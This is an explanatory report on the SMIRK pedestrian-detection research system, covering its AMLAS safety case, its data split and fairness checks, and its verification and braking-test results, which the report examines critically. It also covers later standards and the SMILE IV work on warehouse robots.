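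AMLAS calls for three separate sets of data. Developers train and tune the network on the development data and check their work on the internal test data. Independent testers use the verification data, which must not have influenced the network. In SMILE III, Semcon led the development with support from RISE. Infotiv engineers who had taken no part in the development did the verification.

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
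|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure appears in more than one set, so the network could not pass the test by memorizing figures from training. This split is stricter than the usual random division of images. But the surroundings hardly differ between the sets, so the test does not show whether the network would work on a different road.

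### Fairness and the EU checklist

The team compared the mix of pedestrians in SMIRK's data with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men made up 57 per cent of the pedestrians killed, adult women 31 per cent and under-20s 12 per cent. In SMIRK's data the shares are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. Borg and colleagues deliberately raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias.

Because there were eight figures, each with the same number of scenarios, the shares could only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The catalogue also limited the team to balancing gender and age, and even that was constrained because the only child was a boy and the only construction worker was a man. A more serious weakness is that the balance applies to the three data sets combined and not to the training set, which had two men, one woman and no children.

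The concern with fairness came partly from a related study, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), which applied the list to an early design of SMIRK. The study treated the system as if a fictional supplier, Company X, were developing it for a car maker. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had published the list in 2020 as a set of questions that organisations can use to assess their own systems. It covers human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability.

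Most of the questions made sense for a braking system, except those about accessibility and people forming unhealthy attachments to an AI, because SMIRK never communicates with the driver directly. The car maker designs the dashboard, so it would have to decide how to show whether SMIRK is ready to intervene. Borg and colleagues set aside the questions about society and the environment as too broad for a single supplier. They found that existing safety and security standards would cover most of the work on robustness.

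The study also discussed future versions of SMIRK that would learn from cars on the road. Such a system could detect that it had missed a pedestrian if the driver braked or the car crashed. Drivers would have to report ghost braking themselves, perhaps with a button, because the system could not detect it this way. Real footage would also raise privacy problems that footage of simulated pedestrians does not.

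Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply with the list, but much of that compliance consists of steps Company X would take, such as training its staff in fairness and consulting wheelchair users, elderly people and ethnic minorities. The exercise is more useful as a test of the list itself. The researchers asked for versions suited to different development stages and industries, and for fewer overlapping questions.

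### How the safety case fits together

AMLAS divides the work into six stages, which engineers repeat as the design changes. The stages require a total of 34 documents, data sets and other items.

| Stage | Work | Main items for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role in the system's safety | System description, operational design domain |
| 2. Requirements | Turn system hazards into requirements for the component | The two hazard requirements and their limits |
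| 3. Data | Specify, produce and check the data | Data requirements, the three data sets |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | The trained network, a development log |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on unused data | Infotiv's results and test log |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the whole system | Driving scenarios, a log of known errors |

Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to the reasoning and evidence behind them. The argument about missed pedestrians, for example, runs as follows:

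1. The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements throughout the operational design domain.
2. It does so partly because the trained model identifies pedestrians when the time to collision is under 4 seconds.
3. The model does this because it meets the numerical limits and works for different poses, sizes and appearances.
4. It meets them on the verification data, and the evidence is Infotiv's test results.

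The last step depends on three more claims: that the testers were independent, that the verification data were adequate, and that the test platform represents the platform the system will run on. SMIRK meets the third almost automatically because both platforms are Pro-SiVIC, but for a real car it would be one of the hardest to support.

The argument about ghost braking is shorter. Borg and colleagues present the safety cage as the solution and cite the earlier SMILE research on supervisors. But that research used other methods on small images and found their performance unstable, so the claim depends on SMIRK's own tests.

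Some of the evidence comes from two formal inspections by reviewers from the partner organisations, one of the requirements and one of the plans for the data. Each reviewer first worked alone, and the team then used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults remained undetected. For example, if one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The requirements inspection led the team to add some on pedestrians' size and appearance.

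The safety case covers only the machine learning component. RISE assumes, without trying to show, that the surrounding development meets ISO 26262 and that the software tools are sound. These limits are reasonable for a research project, but a car maker would have to show that both assumptions hold before arguing that the whole system is safe.

### Lessons from building it

The simulated data was weakest in its examples without pedestrians. Real footage is full of signposts, bins, trees and animals, so a network trained on ordinary driving learns to tell pedestrians from other objects. In Pro-SiVIC, nothing appears unless someone scripts it, and the scenery barely changes apart from drifting clouds. The developers had to add images of cylinders before the network could learn to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes. Only about 2 per cent of the development images contain no pedestrian,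 and most of those show empty road. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify examples without pedestrians for simulated data is an open question.

The radar was simplified too. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had the same spherical one. The researchers could see whether a simulated pedestrian looked realistic, but they would have needed a sensor expert to judge its radar signature. They acknowledge that better signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

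The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility for the system's safety. Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions about liability can halt a project. The team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what, and added disclaimers. They accept that this weakens the work, because an assessor normally wants to know who made each decision and whether that person was competent to make it.

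Finding permanent storage for the data, about 185 GB, was also hard. GitHub, which hosts the code, strongly recommends keeping a repository under 5 GB, and no partner offered to pay for storage after the project ended. After long negotiations, AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, agreed to host the images. Socha and colleagues describe the training data as publicly available, but AI Sweden's *smirk and moresmirk datasets* page lists 120 GB and offers access to the organisation's partners. Anyone can download the code, but an outsider who wants to retrain the network may first have to request the images or generate them again in Pro-SiVIC.

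## What SMIRK's tests showed, and the work that followed (2022–2026)

Infotiv's engineers tested SMIRK's pedestrian detector on 208,884 simulated images, which showed three human figures and two shapes that the developers had kept out of training. They ran the detector alone and then with the autoencoder, the part of the safety cage that rejects unfamiliar objects. Borg and colleagues report these results for four of the numerical limits:

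| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version met all four limits. The detector alone produced too many false positives. The autoencoder removed most of them but also rejected real pedestrians, often in several images in a row.

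Borg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. They had set a limit of 1 per cent for repeated misses in the requirement, but in the results they compared the observed 2.3 per cent with a limit of 3 per cent. The published journal article has the same mismatch.

The figures for identified pedestrians understate the detector's performance because the researchers divided by all the images, including those with no pedestrian. In images that showed a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector found 99.9 per cent of pedestrians on its own and 98 per cent with the autoencoder. SMIRK also met the two remaining limits easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it took at most 52 milliseconds per image, about half the time allowed.

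### Pyramids and distant children

Without the cage, the detector was bad at telling shapes from people. It produced 990 false positives over all distances. The breakdown by type of pedestrian covers 534 of them and all but 1,000 of the images. If the remaining 456 false positives and 1,000 images belong to the scenarios with shapes, the detector reported a pedestrian in nearly half of those images. Its overall false positive rate was low only because fewer than one image in 200 came from such a scenario.

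The autoencoder rejected all of these shapes. This is good evidence for the cage, although the test was probably easy, because a cube and a pyramid on an otherwise empty road look very little like a person.

Most of the other false positives (512) came from images of the child, and the autoencoder removed none of them. In all but five, the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirement. A child at that distance covers very few pixels, so a small error in the position of the box can fail the overlap test. Suppose the true box is 5 pixels wide and 14 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size one pixel too far left and three pixels too high. The boxes share 44 pixels and together cover 96, so the intersection over union is 0.46, just under the required 0.5.

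Such a false positive could not cause ghost braking, because the car should brake for a child in its path no matter how badly the bounding box fits.

### The missed construction worker

Adding the autoencoder raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues don't say which pedestrians account for the 2,762 lost detections, but readers can work this out from their tables, which give separate results for men, women and children. The verification data contained one figure of each kind, and the man was the construction worker.

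| Figure | Detections lost to the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Construction worker | 2,546 |
| Child | 203 |
| Woman in business clothes | 13 |

All of these losses occurred within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about 30,700 images at that range, and SMIRK missed the worker in about 2,600 of them, or 8.5 per cent, which is above the 7 per cent limit. The overall rate was only 3.2 per cent because SMIRK rarely missed the other two figures.

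Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, the group they considered most difficult, and found a miss rate of 0.81 per cent within 50 metres. They report no such check for men. The results for the worker are also hard to reconcile with the requirement that SMIRK work for pedestrians of any appearance.

The likely explanation is clothing. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder may have classed a man in work clothes as unlike that data once he was close enough for the clothes to show. The developers' own tests could not have revealed the problem, because the figures in them were dressed much like the ones in training. In those tests, SMIRK had lost only 20 detections within 80 metres because of the autoencoder.

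The detector itself missed the worker in only 54 images across all distances, but the cage then rejected thousands of its correct detections. Studies of other supervisors have found that networks can often handle unfamiliar images, and here the mistake would affect people who work on roads. A car maker could add construction workers to the training data, but other unusual clothes would cause the same problem.

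A smaller weakness was in detecting pedestrians at the edge of the picture, where only part of the body is visible. SMIRK with its cage missed 226 of 1,031, or 22 per cent. Borg and colleagues recorded this in the log of known errors that AMLAS requires.

### Braking tests

The team also ran the whole system in the simulator, because tests on single images do not show whether a car stops in time. They varied the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. They selected 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations as test scenarios, and 13 of 324 for the shapes.

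Pairwise testing, the method used to select the scenarios, is meant to include every pair of categories at least once, because many faults appear only when two conditions occur together. Six figures and five directions alone make 30 pairs, so the 25 scenarios cannot include every pair, although Borg and colleagues write that they do. Only one scenario had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision.

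SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, each time as soon as the radar indicated a collision less than 4 seconds away. It avoided a collision in 23 of them, including all four with the construction worker. The smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian in those 23 was 1 metre.

In the first collision, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The two were closing at about 19 metres per second, so SMIRK had roughly one second before impact. The car hardly slowed, hitting the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. In the second collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact.

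Borg and colleagues point to the short distances, but these explain only part of this. If the car had immediately slowed by 8 metres per second every second, it would have hit the runner at about 3 metres per second. In the second scenario, it would have stopped within 8 metres. The simulated car must have braked later or less strongly than that, and the published measurements do not show which.

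Both collisions counted as passed tests because the criterion was that SMIRK start braking. That is a reasonable test of the pedestrian detector but a weak test of a braking system. The results are also harder to interpret because many of the recorded car speeds fall outside the category planned for the scenario.

None of the 13 shape scenarios caused ghost braking. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in the numerical values, and again every test passed. The two rounds included 26 trials with shapes. These were not a random sample of real encounters, but even if they had been, 26 successes would be compatible with a ghost-braking rate as high as 11 per cent.

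### How far the claim of safety goes

The title *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is much bolder than the evidence supports. The tests covered only SMIRK's very narrow operational design domain, with a simplified radar. The researchers did not systematically study which parts of the safety case would carry over to a real car. They expected the requirements to transfer fairly well, and the work on data and deployment to change the most. They also wrote SMIRK in Python for easy access to machine-learning tools, though they consider the language a poor choice for safety-critical software.

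Nobody certified SMIRK, though its safety case went through the partners' workshops and the journal's peer review. The safety case's first three authors decided in an online meeting that SMIRK had passed the system tests for its two main safety requirements. All three worked for RISE or Semcon, which had developed the detector. An assessor responsible for approving a car for the road would probably have asked why the limit on repeated misses had changed from 1 to 3 per cent.

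However, outsiders can find such problems only because the team published so much. Borg and colleagues claim that the safety case is complete, and they invite others to scrutinise the claim. A manufacturer's safety case is usually confidential, so outsiders might never find a similar mismatch in one.

Some of SMIRK's braking results may also depend on the simulator, because the tests used only Pro-SiVIC. For *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and a different group of colleagues had tested PeVi, the pedestrian warning system on which SMIRK is modelled. They ran the same scenarios in Pro-SiVIC and in PreScan, another commercial simulator. Both simulators exposed weaknesses in PeVi, but the safety violations differed, as did the movements of the cars and pedestrians. The researchers recommended testing in more than one simulator.

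SMIRK's test scenarios came from a fixed grid, and a system can pass at every point on a grid and still fail between two of them. Search-based testing instead uses an algorithm to look for failures. The algorithm runs a set of scenarios, scores how dangerous each one was, slightly changes the most dangerous ones and repeats the process.

Some of the SMIRK researchers had used this method to test pedestrian detection and emergency braking in Apollo, a self-driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. They entered the work in a 2021 competition for testing autonomous vehicles. According to the summary in Infotiv's *Publications* (2026), the search was better than random testing at finding failures and found a wider variety of them. Borg and colleagues planned to try such methods on SMIRK. A search could have started from the two collisions and looked for the distance and speed at which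 SMIRK begins to fail.

### New jobs and new standards

Some of the researchers changed jobs after SMILE III. When Borg and colleagues presented the safety case at a conference in September 2023, Borg was working for the software company CodeScene, and Mahshid Helali Moghadam, another RISE researcher, had joined the truck maker Scania. The team had worried that research software tends to depend on individual champions and that nobody pays for its upkeep once a project ends, so they made a named unit at RISE responsible for SMIRK. RISE's installation instructions still require Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in June 2023.

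The standards have also changed since SMIRK's developers followed the preliminary 2019 edition of SOTIF. The full standard came out in 2022, and in December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF with guidance on the whole life of an AI component, from requirements and training data to monitoring after release. Borg and colleagues had said that future safety cases would have to satisfy it. Much of their material should be reusable because AMLAS covers many of the same activities, but someone would have to map the 34 items in SMIRK's safety case to the new requirements.

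### SMILE IV: from cars to small robots

RISE began SMILE IV in September 2023 to apply the earlier methods to two kinds of small autonomous vehicle, transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. Vinnova's entry lists the aims:

- a safety strategy and architecture for services that use connected robots
- algorithms that detect anomalies in time series
- a way to combine simulated and real data while meeting safety requirements throughout the life of the AI.

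The focus on time series is a change from SMIRK, whose autoencoder checked one image at a time. A supervisor that follows a sequence of measurements could detect, for example, that a robot is drifting off course even though each camera image looks normal. It might also avoid rejecting a person because of one odd image.

The project was due to end on 30 November 2026, and RISE and its partners said it would also support two industrial PhD students. These are plans, and Vinnova's entry, which dates from September 2023, contains no results.

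One published product is SIMLAN, an open-source simulator that Ebadi and Aronsson developed at Infotiv with support from SMILE IV and a second project (*Vision-Based Multi-Camera Robotics Simulation*, 2026). It models a Volvo Trucks warehouse in Gothenburg, where robots carry loads among forklifts and workers. Volvo mounted the cameras on the ceiling instead of on the robots. A computer cluster identifies obstacles in the camera images, merges them into a single map and sends the robots commands over Wi-Fi (Volvo Group, *AI transporters push the boundaries of modern manufacturing*).

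In SIMLAN, the cameras locate each robot by a printed marker. Simple rules stop a robot if it touches something, enters a forbidden area or disappears from the cameras' view. These rules are closer to the first SMILE project's idea of a simple, deterministic cage than SMIRK's autoencoder was. Choosing a safe action is also easier than for a car, because a slow factory robot can usually stop. But the collision sensor responds only to contact, so it can limit an injury but cannot prevent a collision.

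SIMLAN's simulated people are also more realistic than SMIRK's. Software finds 33 points on a person's body in a video, and a neural network converts them into settings for the 47 joints of a simulated figure. To train the network without manual labelling, the developers put the figure into random poses and recorded the body points the software found in each.

In the paper's only experiment, Ebadi and Aronsson ran the simulator with up to 12 cameras and found that it slowed down as they added more. They did not measure how often the system overlooks a person or whether the stopping rules prevent injuries. SIMLAN is therefore a tool for producing safety evidence later, much as Pro-SiVIC was for SMIRK.

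Other research on Volvo's robots shows what a safety case for them would have to cover. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes a working installation in a truck factory. Thanh Bui of RISE, who had also worked on SMIRK, is a co-author. Ceiling cameras can see past obstacles that block a robot's own sensors, and a central computer can run larger models than a robot can carry, but the robots then depend on the network. Brorsson and colleagues therefore propose an architecture in which robots keep some ability to act by themselves if the connection or the cameras fail. The system must also predict where people and forklifts will go, and those predictions can quickly become wrong when someone changes direction.

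SIMLAN does not model delivery robots, which are a harder case. They travel among people not trained to work near them, on streets without ceiling cameras, so they have to rely much more on their own sensors.
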